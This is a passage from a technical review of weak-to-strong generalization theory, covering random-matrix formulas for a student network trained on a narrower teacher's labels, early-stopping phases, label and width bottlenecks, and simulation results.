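Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, allow the student to learn its features during fine-tuning. Their target is a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. The teacher specializes in one task. The student is a larger two-layer network with separate groups of units for each task. Its pre-training has identified which s-dimensional subspace contains each direction, but not the direction itself. For the teacher's task, they prove that about s^1.5 training steps, up to logarithmic factors, align a constant fraction of the relevant units with the true direction.

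The error in this alignment also cannot be smaller than the largest of three quantities: the teacher's error in approximating its task, the misalignment of the teacher's own units, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. The theorem therefore does not show that the student surpasses the teacher on the teacher's task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its teacher because it learns the teacher's task and keeps what it had learned about the others, which the teacher never learned. In their simulation, units for the taught task reached an alignment of about 0.95, and units for the other task stayed near 1. They do not analyse the training of the output layer, so their result gives no bound on the student's prediction error to compare with L_TE².

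## Sharper rates from random matrix theory

For ReLU networks, the results so far leave a gap between the exponent 1.49 and the limit of 2. Oliveira and Paquette keep the same setup but use random matrix theory to calculate the errors instead of bounding them. For targets made of harmonics of a single degree, their formulas give the full quadratic improvement, with much narrower teachers than the proved bound requires. Nobody has yet proved that these formulas describe real ReLU networks.

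### The edge of the teacher's capacity

The teacher's error depends on its randomly drawn hidden units, but with many units and many dimensions, different draws should give nearly the same error. A deterministic equivalent is a nonrandom formula for that common value.

Here the formula needs one new number, ν, which solves

Σ λ/(λ + ν) = m, with the sum running over all eigendirections.

(Oliveira and Paquette write this as tr[Ψ(Ψ + ν)⁻¹] = m, where Ψ is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues.) A direction whose eigenvalue is far above ν adds almost 1 to the sum, and a direction far below ν adds almost nothing. A wider teacher has a smaller ν. The teacher's error is then

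L_TE = Σ c² ν/(λ + ν),

where c is the target's coefficient in a direction, as before. If λ is much larger than ν, the factor ν/(λ + ν) is close to 0 and the teacher captures that part of the target. If λ is much smaller, the factor is close to 1 and the teacher misses it. So ν marks the edge of the teacher's capacity.

Having too few units also acts like a ridge penalty on the teacher, even though no explicit penalty is imposed. In each direction, the average teacher has the fraction λ/(λ + ν) of the target's coefficient, as ridge regression with penalty ν would.

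The two-input example is a quick test of the formula. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/4 and its teacher has one unit, so ν solves 1/(1 + ν) + 0.25/(0.25 + ν) = 1. This gives ν = 0.5 and L_TE = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, which is exactly the average error over random Gaussian weights. The error of a single one-unit teacher can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the teacher in the example, with weights (1, 1), had an error of 0.20. In the worked example with 1000 units, ν is 0.11 and the formula gives 0.099. Redrawing those units typically changes the error by only a few per cent.

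### A falling bias and a growing variance

The split of the student's error into a squared bias and a variance, taken over random teachers, can now be written out. For the bias, take one direction. The average teacher has the coefficient cλ/(λ + ν), and the student has learned the fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of it. The average student therefore falls short of c by c(ν + λe^(−λt))/(λ + ν). Squaring and adding up gives the squared bias:

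B(t) = Σ c² ((ν + λe^(−λt))/(λ + ν))².

It falls as training goes on, but not to zero, because the average teacher's own shortfall remains.

The variance follows from what happens without early stopping. A fully trained student has the teacher's error L_TE, so its variance must be L_TE − B(∞), which works out as

V(∞) = Σ c² νλ/(λ + ν)².

This is the size of the teacher's random error. According to the random-matrix calculation, that error is spread over the eigendirections in proportion to λ/(λ + ν)², a quantity that peaks at λ = ν. By time t the student has copied the share

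H(t) = [Σ λ(1 − e^(−λt))²/(λ + ν)²] / [Σ λ/(λ + ν)²],

which rises from 0 to 1. The student's error is therefore

L_ST(t) = B(t) + V(∞)H(t).

This can fall far below L_TE if the bias reaches its floor before the student has copied much of the random error.

The quadratic limit now takes two lines to prove. The variance is never negative, and dropping the exponential can only make the bias smaller, so at every stopping time

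L_ST(t) ≥ Σ c² (ν/(λ + ν))².

The numbers c² add up to 1, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of squares. L_TE is the average of the same quantities before squaring, with the same weights. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, hence

L_ST(t) ≥ L_TE².

This is Theorem 1 of Oliveira and Paquette, and it holds for any activation and any target. However, it applies to the formulas, whereas the earlier limit of ¾L_TE² applies to the networks. The last step holds with equality when all the target's directions share one eigenvalue. Harmonics of the same degree share an eigenvalue, so targets of a single degree are the natural place to look for a student that reaches the limit.

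### What the formulas assume

Let P₀ be the projection onto the functions that the teacher's units cannot produce. The teacher's error is the mean square of that part of the target, so it can be written with one copy of P₀, which the calculation replaces by ν/(λ + ν) in each direction. The student's error also contains a product, P₀SP₀, where S multiplies each direction by (1 − e^(−λt))². Replacing each copy of P₀ separately would lose the variance, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. Oliveira and Paquette therefore add a small multiple of S to the random matrix behind P₀ and differentiate its deterministic equivalent with respect to that multiple to recover the variance term.

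These steps use Stein's lemma, by which the average of Z·f(Z) equals the average of f′(Z) when Z is standard Gaussian. Other distributions add terms that depend on skewness, heavy tails and other departures from the Gaussian shape. The calculation leaves out these terms, along with some others that should vanish in high dimension.

To transfer the results to ReLU networks, Oliveira and Paquette assume (Assumption 1) that as the dimension d grows, the ratio of each true error to its formula tends to 1 in probability at every stopping time their theorems use. This combines the claim that the formulas are accurate for Gaussian features with the claim that ReLU features behave like Gaussian ones with the same covariance, which is Gaussian universality. Requiring the ratio to tend to 1 is demanding when the error is small. If the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d²,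 a discrepancy of order 1/d² hardly matters for the teacher but could be as large as the student's entire error.

Universality is far from obvious here because the real coefficients depend on one another, while their Gaussian substitutes would be independent. In 32 dimensions, a unit's 32 hidden weights fix its coefficients in 527 quadratic directions and 51,832 directions of degree 4. The argument for universality is heuristic. The relevant sums combine many almost independent quantities, so something like the central limit theorem should make the difference negligible.

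Proofs exist for some related settings. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, replace the features with Gaussian ones step by step and show that the training and test errors end up the same. Their theorem covers the proportional regime, where the dimension, the number of units and the number of examples all grow at the same rate. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, prove a version for ridge regression on deep random features when the learner and the target share their intermediate layers. They only conjecture that it holds more widely.

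A teacher with d³ units is outside the proportional regime. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes non-universal behaviour of random features under quadratic scaling, where sizes grow like the square of the dimension. This doesn't settle the case of a teacher trained on the whole population, but it means universality needs an argument in each new regime. Many calculations adopt universality as a working hypothesis, as *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) does.

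The other half of Assumption 1, the accuracy of the formulas, is better supported. Oliveira and Paquette note that Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz proved a close approximation for ridge regression with random features, and that its infinite-data limit is exactly the teacher formula above. For two stages of training, the nearest result is in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, which also covers ridge regression. The result assumes that quadratic expressions in the features are rarely far from their averages, and it bounds the difference between the student's true error and the formula. Because the bound is on the difference, not the ratio, it is informative only when it is small compared with the student's error. Oliveira and Paquette expect the remaining gap to be technical, but they have not closed it.

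### Targets of a single degree

Suppose the target is one harmonic of degree k₀ ≥ 1, and the teacher has m = d^α ReLU units. There are about d^k harmonics of degree k, each with an eigenvalue of order d^(−(k+1)), so each admissible degree contributes order 1/d to the sum of the eigenvalues.

The directions above the edge are too few to account for all of m in the equation for ν, so a constant fraction of m must come from the far more numerous directions below the edge, where λ/(λ + ν) is roughly λ/ν. The eigenvalues below the edge sum to order 1/d, so m is of order 1/(dν), and ν is of order d^(−(α+1)).

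For a target of degree k₀, the teacher's error is ν/(λ + ν) with λ of order d^(−(k₀+1)). If α is at most k₀, this is of order 1, and the teacher learns little. If α is larger,

L_TE is of order d^(−(α−k₀)).

The student stops at

T = (log m + log(1/L_TE))/λ,

when the fraction of the target's direction still to be learned is L_TE/m. Putting this into the bias gives L_TE²(1 + (1 − L_TE)/m)², which is almost exactly L_TE². By the same time the student has copied at most a share of order L_TE of the teacher's random error, so the variance is also at most of order L_TE². The student's error is therefore of the order of the square of the teacher's, and by Theorem 1 no stopping time could improve on that order.

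For a quadratic target and a teacher with d³ units, k₀ = 2 and α = 3. The edge ν is of order d^(−4), between the eigenvalues for degree 2 (order d^(−3)) and degree 4 (order d^(−5)). The teacher's error is of order 1/d and the student's is of order 1/d². As d grows, the teacher's error approaches 0.071/d.

We can also solve the equation for ν using the exact eigenvalues in 32 dimensions. The table gives the results for a quadratic target, with the student stopped at T.

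| Teacher's units m | Teacher's error L_TE | L_TE squared | Student's error L_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.025 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |
| 32,768 (= 32³) | 0.0017 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000030 |

With 1,000 units the student cuts the error almost fivefold, and with 32,768 units by a factor of more than 500. The proved bound for the same target does not guarantee any gain below about 350 million units. The stopping time doesn't need to be precise either. In the last row, the student's error stays below twice L_TE² from about t = 1.6 million to t = 17 million.

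Oliveira and Paquette prove the same two rates for any activation that grows at most exponentially, after rescaling the inputs to the hidden units to a typical size of 1. The calculation uses only the eigenvalues' orders of magnitude at two degrees, the target's and one beyond the teacher's capacity, and a bound on the sum of the eigenvalues. As before, the activation must be able to produce harmonics of the target's degree. Polynomial activations are a further exception, because a polynomial of degree p produces nothing above degree p. A teacher with many more than d^p units therefore fits every function the network can represent, and the student has nothing to correct.

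### Stopping too early or too late

To see how much the stopping time matters, Oliveira and Paquette replace the target's eigenvalue in T with the eigenvalue for another degree γ. The student then stops when it has learned the teacher's function up to degree γ and very little beyond. They count the result as weak-to-strong generalization only if the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by a power of d, so halving the teacher's error in every dimension does not qualify.

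Two errors compete. One is the bias, which has the floor L_TE² once the student has learned the target. The other is the random error copied from the teacher. At a stop below the teacher's capacity, the student has copied a share of order d^(−2(α−γ)), apart from logarithms, so this second error is of order

d^(−2(α−γ)) × L_TE.

The bias floor can be written as d^(−(α−k₀)) × L_TE. The two are equal when 2(α − γ) = α − k₀, or γ = (α + k₀)/2. This leads to five phases.

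- If α ≤ k₀, the teacher cannot represent the target, and both errors are of order 1 at every stop.
- If α > k₀ but γ < k₀, the student stops before it has learned the target. Its error is of order 1, however good the teacher is.
- From γ = k₀ to γ = (α + k₀)/2, the bias floor is the larger error and the improvement is quadratic. A factor of (log d)² can appear at the upper end.
- Between (α + k₀)/2 and α, the copied error is larger. The student's error is of order L_TE^ρ, with ρ = (3α − k₀ − 2γ)/(α − k₀), which falls from 2 towards 1 as the stop gets later.
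- From γ = α onwards, the student has copied a fixed share of the teacher's random error, and there is no longer a gain by a power of d.

With k₀ = 2 and α = 3, the fourth phase is empty because the ReLU kernel has no degree between 2.5 and 3. The next possible stop after degree 2 is degree 4, which is too late. The whole sequence of phases appears when the teacher is much wider. For a quadratic target and d⁷ units, the teacher's error is of order d^(−5).

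| Stopping degree γ | Main source of the student's error | Student's error | Power of L_TE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | target not yet learned | order 1 | 0 |
| 2 | bias | d^(−10) | 2 |
| 4 | bias | d^(−10) | 2 |
| 6 | copied random error | d^(−7) | 1.4 |
| 8 or higher | copied random error | d^(−5) | 1 |

In this table, moving the stop from degree 2 to degree 4 lengthens training by a factor of order d² but doesn't change the rate. Stopping at degree 1 shortens training by a factor of order d, but the student then performs very poorly. So if the teacher is wide enough, stopping somewhat late does much less harm than stopping too early.

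### Targets with several degrees

Most targets have parts of several degrees, and the student learns them at different times. The formulas cover such targets by summing over degrees. Each part contributes its share of the target's mean square times the error for a target of that degree alone, with the same ν and stopping time for every part.

Let k₀ now be the highest degree in the target. If the teacher's capacity exceeds it, so that α > k₀, every stop with k₀ ≤ γ < α reduces the error by a power of d, whatever the proportions of the parts. Oliveira and Paquette give the reduction as a factor of order d^(α−k₀) throughout this window. For late stops, that factor is inconsistent with their own phases for a single degree, though the error still falls by some power of d. Beyond γ = (α + k₀)/2, the copied random error limits the reduction to a factor of order d^(2(α−γ)). In the example with d⁷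 units, a stop at degree 6 reduces the error by a factor of order d², rather than the stated d⁵.

The student can also stop before it has learned the highest degree, as long as little of the target lies above the degree where it stops. The unlearned part sets a lower bound on the student's error. If γ is below α, the student improves on the teacher's error by a power of d exactly when this bound is smaller than the teacher's error by a power of d.

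Two examples, each with a large part of degree 2 and a small part of degree 4, show how the quadratic improvement can fail.

In the first, the teacher has d³ units and the degree-4 part has mean square c/d, for a constant c. The teacher can learn degree 2 with an error of order 1/d, but it lacks the capacity for degree 4 and misses nearly all of the c/d. Its total error still goes to zero as d grows. Early stopping reduces the degree-2 error to order 1/d², but the missing c/d remains at every stopping time, because the teacher's labels contain almost none of the degree-4 part. If c is about 0.071, the teacher's degree-2 and degree-4 errors are equal in high dimension, and the best student halves the total error by removing the degree-2 error. A smaller c would allow a larger factor, but the factor does not grow with d. The gain depends on whether the teacher can represent every part of the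 target, so a small teacher error does not guarantee a large gain.

In the second example, the teacher has d⁵ units and can learn both parts. Its error is of order d^(−3), so a quadratic improvement would bring the student's error to order d^(−6). If the student stops after degree 2, it misses the degree-4 part, whose mean square w is of order d^(−5), so its error is of order d^(−5). If it goes on to learn degree 4, it also copies the spurious degree-4 terms that the teacher introduced while fitting the degree-2 part. Their mean square A is also of order d^(−5).

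No time in between escapes the conflict. Let y be the fraction of degree 4 that the student has yet to learn. The two errors add up to at least

wy² + A(1 − y)²,

and the smallest value of this expression is wA/(w + A), which is still of order d^(−5). If w and A are equal, the best choice is to stop when the student has learned half of degree 4, and that halves the error compared with either extreme. Since L_TE is of order d^(−3), the best possible student error is of order L_TE^(5/3). On its own, each of the two parts would allow a quadratic improvement, but at different stopping times.

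The student in the second example still gains by a factor of order d², and the shortfall is mild. For the case w = A, Oliveira and Paquette state without proof that in high dimension the best error exceeds L_TE² by a factor of d/48. The conflict is therefore hard to see unless d is well above 48, and at d = 48 the teacher already has about 250 million units.

### Comparison with the 2025 bound

The bound proved by Medvedev and colleagues shows a gain only above about d^(2k₀) units, whereas the formulas show one above about d^(k₀). Oliveira and Paquette also compared the exponents for teachers with d^α units and targets of a single degree. Over a range of widths above its threshold, the older bound gives the exponent 2 − k₀/(α − k₀). The exponent then gets worse over the next range of widths, because the part of the bound for slowly learned mistakes becomes the largest. The table shows the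 exponents for a quadratic target, ignoring logarithms.

| Teacher's units | Teacher's error | Exponent from the proved bound | Exponent from the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| d³ | d^(−1) | no gain shown | 2 |
| d⁵ | d^(−3) | 1.33 | 2 |
| d⁸ | d^(−6) | 1.67 | 2 |
| d¹² | d^(−10) | 1.40 | 2 |

The older bound's best exponent over all degrees and widths is 5/3, the value given above for d⁸ units. (The same number appears in the mixed-target example by coincidence.) As the teacher gets wider, the bound's exponent tends to 3/2, which is consistent with the exponent of 1.49 at fixed dimension. For late stopping, the older bound shows no gain once γ reaches α/2, whereas the formulas show a gain until γ reaches α.

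The older theorem still has two advantages. Its bound on the ratio of the two errors holds for actual random networks without assuming universality. The bound also holds in a fixed dimension as the teacher gets wider, which is the natural setting when the task stays the same and only the network grows. The rates of Oliveira and Paquette require the dimension to grow with the teacher, so even a proof of Assumption 1 would leave the fixed-dimension case open.

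## Other models: when a fully trained student keeps its gain

In the idealised model, a fully trained student copies its teacher because it has a label for every possible input and enough hidden units to fit them all. Real students have neither, and a shortage of either one prevents an exact copy, however long the student trains. The student can then outperform its teacher without early stopping, if what it fails to copy is mostly the teacher's error.

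### A student with too few labels

Zeinalpour and Najafi first consider a shortage of labels. A linear student with one weight per input coordinate computes the same functions as an infinitely wide network of linear units and trains in the same way. Its weights start at zero, and each training example can only move them along that example's input vector, so the weight vector stays a linear combination of the sampled inputs. At convergence the student fits every label. The only such combination that does this is the projection of the teacher's weight vector onto the span of the sampled inputs, so the student loses any part of the teacher's weight vector orthogonal to that span.

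With d input coordinates, d examples are enough to span the whole space, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With N < d examples, the student copies only the part of the teacher that lies in the N-dimensional subspace the examples span.

In the two-input example, the teacher predicts 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂, the target is x₁ and the teacher's error is 0.20. If the student trains on the single point (2, 0.5), which the teacher labels 2, its weights become (0.94, 0.24) and its error is 0.017. If the point is (1, −0.5) instead, the label is 0.4, the weights become (0.32, −0.16) and the error is 0.47. The student's average error when the training point is drawn from a Gaussian is 0.41, about twice the teacher's.

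Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the projection keeps on average at least as large a share of a high-variance direction as of a low-variance one. The shares add up to N, and each lies strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-input example with one label, the shares are 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. If all inputs had the same variance, the shares would be equal and the projection would weaken signal and error alike.

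Their formulas also show what a shortage of labels does in the worked example with 111,001 input coordinates. The average student keeps the fraction λ/(λ + τ) of the teacher's coefficient in each direction, where τ solves

Σ λ/(λ + τ) = N.

This equation is the same as the one for the edge of a teacher's capacity, except that labels replace hidden units. The particular draw of inputs adds a random error. Without early stopping, the student's error is approximately as follows.

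| Teacher-labelled examples N | Error in the signal direction | Error in the noise directions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.000 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 5,400 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 111,001 or more | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The student beats its teacher with between about 350 and 111,000 labels. It keeps most of the signal only if the number of labels, N, is much larger than 111, the total variance of the noise directions. But the projection also keeps roughly N/111,000 of the spurious error, where 111,000 is the number of those directions, so N must be far below 111,000 to remove most of it. Because a random projection always keeps a little of everything, it filters less selectively than early stopping. The best compromise gives an error of 0.018, compared with 0.010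 for early stopping.

### Teacher and student with the same capacity

The projection argument does not require the student to be larger than the teacher. In the first of their two models, Zeinalpour and Najafi give the teacher and the student the same d input coordinates and the same training rule. The teacher fits n < d noisy labels exactly, and the student then fits N fresh examples labelled by the teacher. The kth input coordinate has variance k^(−β), and the target's weights are random, each with mean square 1.

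When d is large, almost all of the teacher's error comes from the label noise it has fitted. For β below 2, the gain with many labels, but still far fewer than d, approaches

(2 − β) × the teacher's error.

With β = 1.8, for example, such a student removes a fifth of its teacher's error. The gain lasts until N reaches d, where the student becomes a copy of its teacher. A student with very few labels misses too much of the target to improve on its teacher. When the noise is low, the smallest useful N grows like (1/σ²)^(1/(β−1)), where σ² is the noise variance. For β = 1.8, halving the noise variance raises this minimum by a factor of about 2.4, because a cleaner teacher has less error to remove, so the student must lose less signal to improve on it.

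For β between 2 and about 2.41, N must exceed a fixed share of d. With β = 2.2, σ² = 0.5 and n = d/2, that share is 8.4%. Zeinalpour and Najafi checked these predictions in 1,000 simulated runs with d = 400 and n = 200.

| β | Noise variance σ² | Values of N at which the simulated student gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | above about 17 |
| 1.8 | 2 | all values below 400 |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | above about 38 |
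| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and again above about 29 |

The separate range at N = 1 or 2 arises because the teacher's error at σ² = 2 is above 2, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of about 1.5. A student that learns almost nothing therefore beats this teacher.

The student's gain in this model depends on the teacher having been trained with too little regularisation, some of which the student supplies. For a target with random weights of equal mean square, ridge regression with penalty σ² has the lowest average error of any method that is linear in the noisy labels. The student only projects the teacher's weights, so its predictions are also linear in those labels. No student of this kind can therefore have a lower average error than a teacher trained with penalty σ².

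Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, also study regression without a penalty and attribute the gain to a reduction in variance. Their teacher and student have different features, and the student's advantage is larger when those features overlap less.

The equal-capacity thresholds are deterministic equivalents, supported by simulation. The evidence is weaker for a fixed number of labels, because those results also assume that the formulas remain valid when N does not grow with d, a case the underlying theorems do not cover. Zeinalpour and Najafi conjecture similar behaviour for other gradually declining variances.

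### A wider student with limited labels or limited width

In their second model, the teacher is again narrower than the student, and its only defect is that it has too few units. The model is the linear network that Medvedev and colleagues analysed, with k signal coordinates of variance 1 and d − k coordinates of small variance. The student has its own random units and N labels, and it trains to convergence. If several sets of weights fit the labels equally well, it ends with the smallest weights.

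If the student has more than d units and more than d labels, it copies the teacher. Otherwise the scarcer of the two resources determines how much of the teacher's error gets through, which Zeinalpour and Najafi call the active bottleneck. Their thresholds use shares of d: θ for the signal coordinates, r_T for the teacher's units, r_S for the student's units and r_N for the labels. If the teacher has more units than there are signal coordinates, let

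Λ = (1 − θ)(r_T − θ)/(1 − r_T).

If it has fewer, Λ is θ − r_T. If r_S or r_N is below θ, the student cannot recover the signal, so it always does worse than its teacher. If both are above θ, there are two cases.

When labels are the scarcer resource, so that r_N is below both r_S and 1, the student gains only if r_N lies between

(A − √(A² − 16θr_S))/4 and (A + √(A² − 16θr_S))/4, with A = r_S + 3θ − Λ.

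If the expression under the root is negative, no number of labels in this range gives a gain.

When width is scarcer, so that r_S is below both r_N and 1, the student gains exactly if

r_S > θ + Λ and r_N > 2r_S(r_S − θ)/(r_S − θ − Λ).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs carry the signal and the teacher has 200 units. Then θ = 0.1, r_T = 0.2 and Λ = 0.9 × 0.1/0.8 = 0.1125. For a student with 2,000 units, A is 2.1875 and the root is about 1.259, so r_N must lie between 0.232 and 0.862. The table gives the result for other widths.

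| Student's units | Number of labels that gives a gain |
|---|---|
| 200 | none |
| 250 | more than 2,000 |
| 500 | more than about 1,390 |
| 900 | more than about 2,090 |
| 1,500 | about 255 to 589 |
| 2,000 | about 232 to 862 |
| unlimited | 200 to 1,000 |

More labels don't hurt the students with 250, 500 or 900 units, because they are too narrow to copy the teacher. The students with 1,500 or more units lose their gain if they get too many labels.

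The width threshold is easiest to understand with unlimited labels. The student then makes two kinds of error. It cannot fit the signal without adding some spurious terms of its own, just as its teacher could not, and it keeps part of the teacher's spurious terms. In units of the small variance, the teacher's error is about

(1 − r_T)/(r_T − θ) = 0.8/0.1 = 8.

A student with 500 units adds an error of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 by the same formula. It also keeps the fraction (r_S − θ)/(1 − θ) = 0.4/0.9 of the teacher's error of 8, which is 3.56. Its total error of 4.81 is 40% below the teacher's. A narrower student keeps less of the teacher's error but adds more of its own. Its total equals the teacher's error at r_S = θ + Λ, or about 213 units, so a student has to be somewhat wider than its teacher to gain.

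Early stopping lowers the student's error far more than limited width does on this problem. If the 900 weak inputs have a total variance of 2, the teacher's error is about 0.017. Limited width can bring the student's error down to about 0.010 at best, even with unlimited labels. An infinitely wide student that trains on the whole population and stops at a good time reaches about 0.0006, roughly twice the square of the teacher's error. Limited width can therefore produce a gain here without early stopping, but not the quadratic improvement.

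The thresholds also give only the sign of the gain. If the teacher has fewer units than there are signal coordinates, most of its error is signal it could not represent, which the student cannot recover. The formulas can still predict a gain, but its share of the teacher's error goes to zero as d grows.

Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated such a case with 400 inputs, 20 signal coordinates and a teacher with 16 units. For a student with 320 units, the limiting thresholds predict a gain between about 45 and 143 labels and again above about 650. Between these ranges, the error rises sharply because least-squares fits become unstable when the number of labels is close to the number of student units. The simulations matched the finite-size formulas closely except near that point. In a control experiment with one resource fixed at 10, below the 20 needed for the signal, the student never beat its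 teacher.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite language-model experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

### Ridge penalties, nonlinear students and classification

An explicit ridge penalty can also preserve the gain at convergence, as it did in the worked example. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, both networks learn from finite samples with such a penalty. The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's only if the student fits fewer eigendirections. For example, suppose the eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) and the target's squared coefficients as k^(−3). If the teacher has n noisy labels and a penalty small enough that it fits about n^0.75 directions, its error falls only as n^(−0.25). The error of a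 student that fits n^(1/3) directions falls as n^(−2/3). With n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, the teacher's error is about 0.1 and the student's about 0.002. This student needs only about 22 hidden units, far fewer than its teacher, so its advantage comes from stronger regularisation, not greater width. Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove a similar result for ridge linear regression in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too small.

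*From Linear to Nonlinear* gives the student a nonlinearity that its teacher lacks. Each input consists of three patches, two with signals about its class and one with noise. Some inputs have only easy signals, some only hard ones and some both. The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds the results. It does no better than chance on inputs with only hard signals, so if these make up 10% of the data, it mislabels about 5% of all inputs. The student is a convolutional network with ReLU units and trainable hidden weights. It can learn the hard signals from inputs that contain both kinds, because the teacher can label those inputs correctly from their easy signals.

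The outcome depends on the amount of data. When data are scarce, the student fits all its labels, including the wrong ones, by memorising the noise patches. The paper proves that even in this regime its test error can be close to the best possible if the sample is large enough, whereas a smaller sample leads to harmful overfitting. When data are abundant, the paper proves that the student reaches near-zero test error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. The paper does not prove that this gain is later lost, but in experiments, training until the student fitted every label brought its test error back close to the teacher's.

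For classification with linear models, Zeinalpour and Najafi cite *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*, in which Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) show a gain for logistic regression trained for a finite time. This result also relies on ending training before convergence, so it belongs with the early-stopping results.

The two-input example shows how stopping early can help a logistic student that, like its teacher, has only two weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student's labels are the signs of the teacher's prediction 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂. The first training step moves the student's weights in proportion to the average of label times input. This average scales each of the teacher's weights by the variance of its input, so the student's weights point along (0.8, 0.2). After this step, the student gets the sign of x₁ wrong for 4.0% of inputs, compared with 14.8%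 for the teacher. With unlimited data, further training turns the student's weights towards the teacher's direction, and the advantage disappears.

A penalty can stop this drift in logistic regression as well. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) analyses a student trained on the teacher's yes-or-no labels with a logistic loss and a ridge penalty. It derives conditions under which the fully trained student predicts the true label of every training input.

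In all these models, the student gains because some restriction blocks more of the teacher's error than of its signal. A restriction that weakens both equally, such as a projection when all inputs have the same variance, gives no gain. Extra labels bring back the teacher's error in models where the shortage of labels was the restriction, but they help in models where the student's width is the bottleneck. If the teacher's error came from fitting noise, a better penalty would have removed much of it, so the student's gain partly reflects the teacher's poor tuning. No choice of output weights could have fixed a teacher with too few units, and the gain over such a teacher comes from the student's greater width combined with the restriction on its training.

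## Simulations, and early stopping in trained neural networks

Simulations are the main evidence about ReLU networks of ordinary size, because the proved bound requires very wide teachers and the random-matrix formulas depend on an unproved assumption. Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks in 16, 32 and 64 dimensions with a linear target. The teachers had 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 hidden units, and the student had 16,384. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

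### Simulated random-feature networks

As the exact solution predicts, the student's error fell below the teacher's, then rose until the two were equal at convergence.

To measure the gain, Medvedev and colleagues took the student's lowest error over the whole of training for each teacher. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two errors, which gave

- L_ST ≈ 0.76 × L_TE^1.55 in 16 dimensions,
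- L_ST ≈ 1.18 × L_TE^1.85 in 32 dimensions,
- L_ST ≈ 1.20 × L_TE^1.90 in 64 dimensions.

All three exponents are higher than the 1.39, 1.44 and 1.47 that the proof gives for very wide teachers in these dimensions under Gaussian universality.

The exponent for 16 dimensions is much lower than the other two, and the best stopping time seemed to jump from one teacher to another. Medvedev and colleagues think that the student was too narrow. Their GPU didn't have enough memory to test a wider one, so they compared the original student with one half as wide, with 8,192 units. The two students' error curves differed most where the teacher's error was smallest, in low dimensions and with wide teachers. They suspect that a wide enough student would show a quadratic improvement in 16 dimensions too.

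A rough calculation supports this explanation. The formulas of Oliveira and Paquette assume an infinitely wide student. Fitting a line to their predictions for the same five teachers gives an exponent of 1.87 in 16 dimensions. A student with a finite number of units, M, also adds spurious terms of its own when it learns a linear function. Their mean square is about Q/(λM), where λ is the eigenvalue for linear functions and Q is the sum of the eigenvalues for higher degrees.

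With 16,384 units, the student's own spurious terms add an estimated error of about 0.0003 in 16 dimensions and 0.0014 in 64. The effect matters more in 16 dimensions, where the widest teacher is so accurate that an infinitely wide student would reach an error of about 0.00006, a fifth of what the spurious terms add. In 64 dimensions, the infinitely wide student's error would be about 0.0125, so the extra 0.0014 hardly matters. Longer training would remove these terms, but the student would also copy more of the teacher's mistakes. Adding the estimated error to the formulas brings all three exponents close to the simulated ones.

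| Dimension | Exponent in the simulations | Exponent from the formulas, infinitely wide student | Exponent from the formulas, with the finite-width estimate added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.55 | 1.87 | 1.49 |
| 32 | 1.85 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 64 | 1.90 | 1.94 | 1.89 |

For linear units, Medvedev and colleagues avoided the problem of a narrow student by using the exact solution for an infinitely wide one. They drew random teachers, fitted them to the target and applied this solution to each. This tests how the teacher's random error is distributed, but not how an actual student network trains. The tasks came from the family in their theorem, in which the input dimension grows with the teacher. For one signal direction and teachers with 128 to 4,096 units, the fit was L_ST ≈ 1.12 × L_TE^2.03.

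They also tried 10 and 100 signal directions. In both cases, the ratio of the student's lowest error to L_TE² approached 1 as the teacher got wider. So the factor k in their theorem, which would allow the student 100 times more error with 100 signal directions, does seem to come from the method of proof.

### What the fitted exponents can show

The fits are only rough evidence about the exponent, for two reasons.

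Finding the student's lowest error requires knowing the true target, so the exponents describe the best gain available from each teacher. A practical stopping rule might do worse.

The range of teachers is also short. In 32 dimensions, the formulas put the five teachers' errors between about 0.69 and 0.034. The predicted exponents from each width to the next are 1.65, 1.95, 2.05 and 1.92. A single fitted exponent averages over these differences, and extending the line to much better teachers is risky. For example, the linear fit has an exponent of 2.03, above the proved limit of 2. This is possible only because the constant 1.12 compensates for the higher exponent at teacher errors between about 0.015 and 0.08. For a teacher with error 0.0001, the same line predicts a student error of 0.85 × L_TE², which the limit rules out.

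### A check on the random-matrix formulas

Oliveira and Paquette tested their formulas on a harder task, a quadratic target, with much wider teachers. In dimension d the teacher had d³ ReLU units, or 21,952 for d = 28. They calculated every average over the inputs exactly, so the only randomness came from the teacher's hidden weights. The student was again infinitely wide and followed the exact solution.

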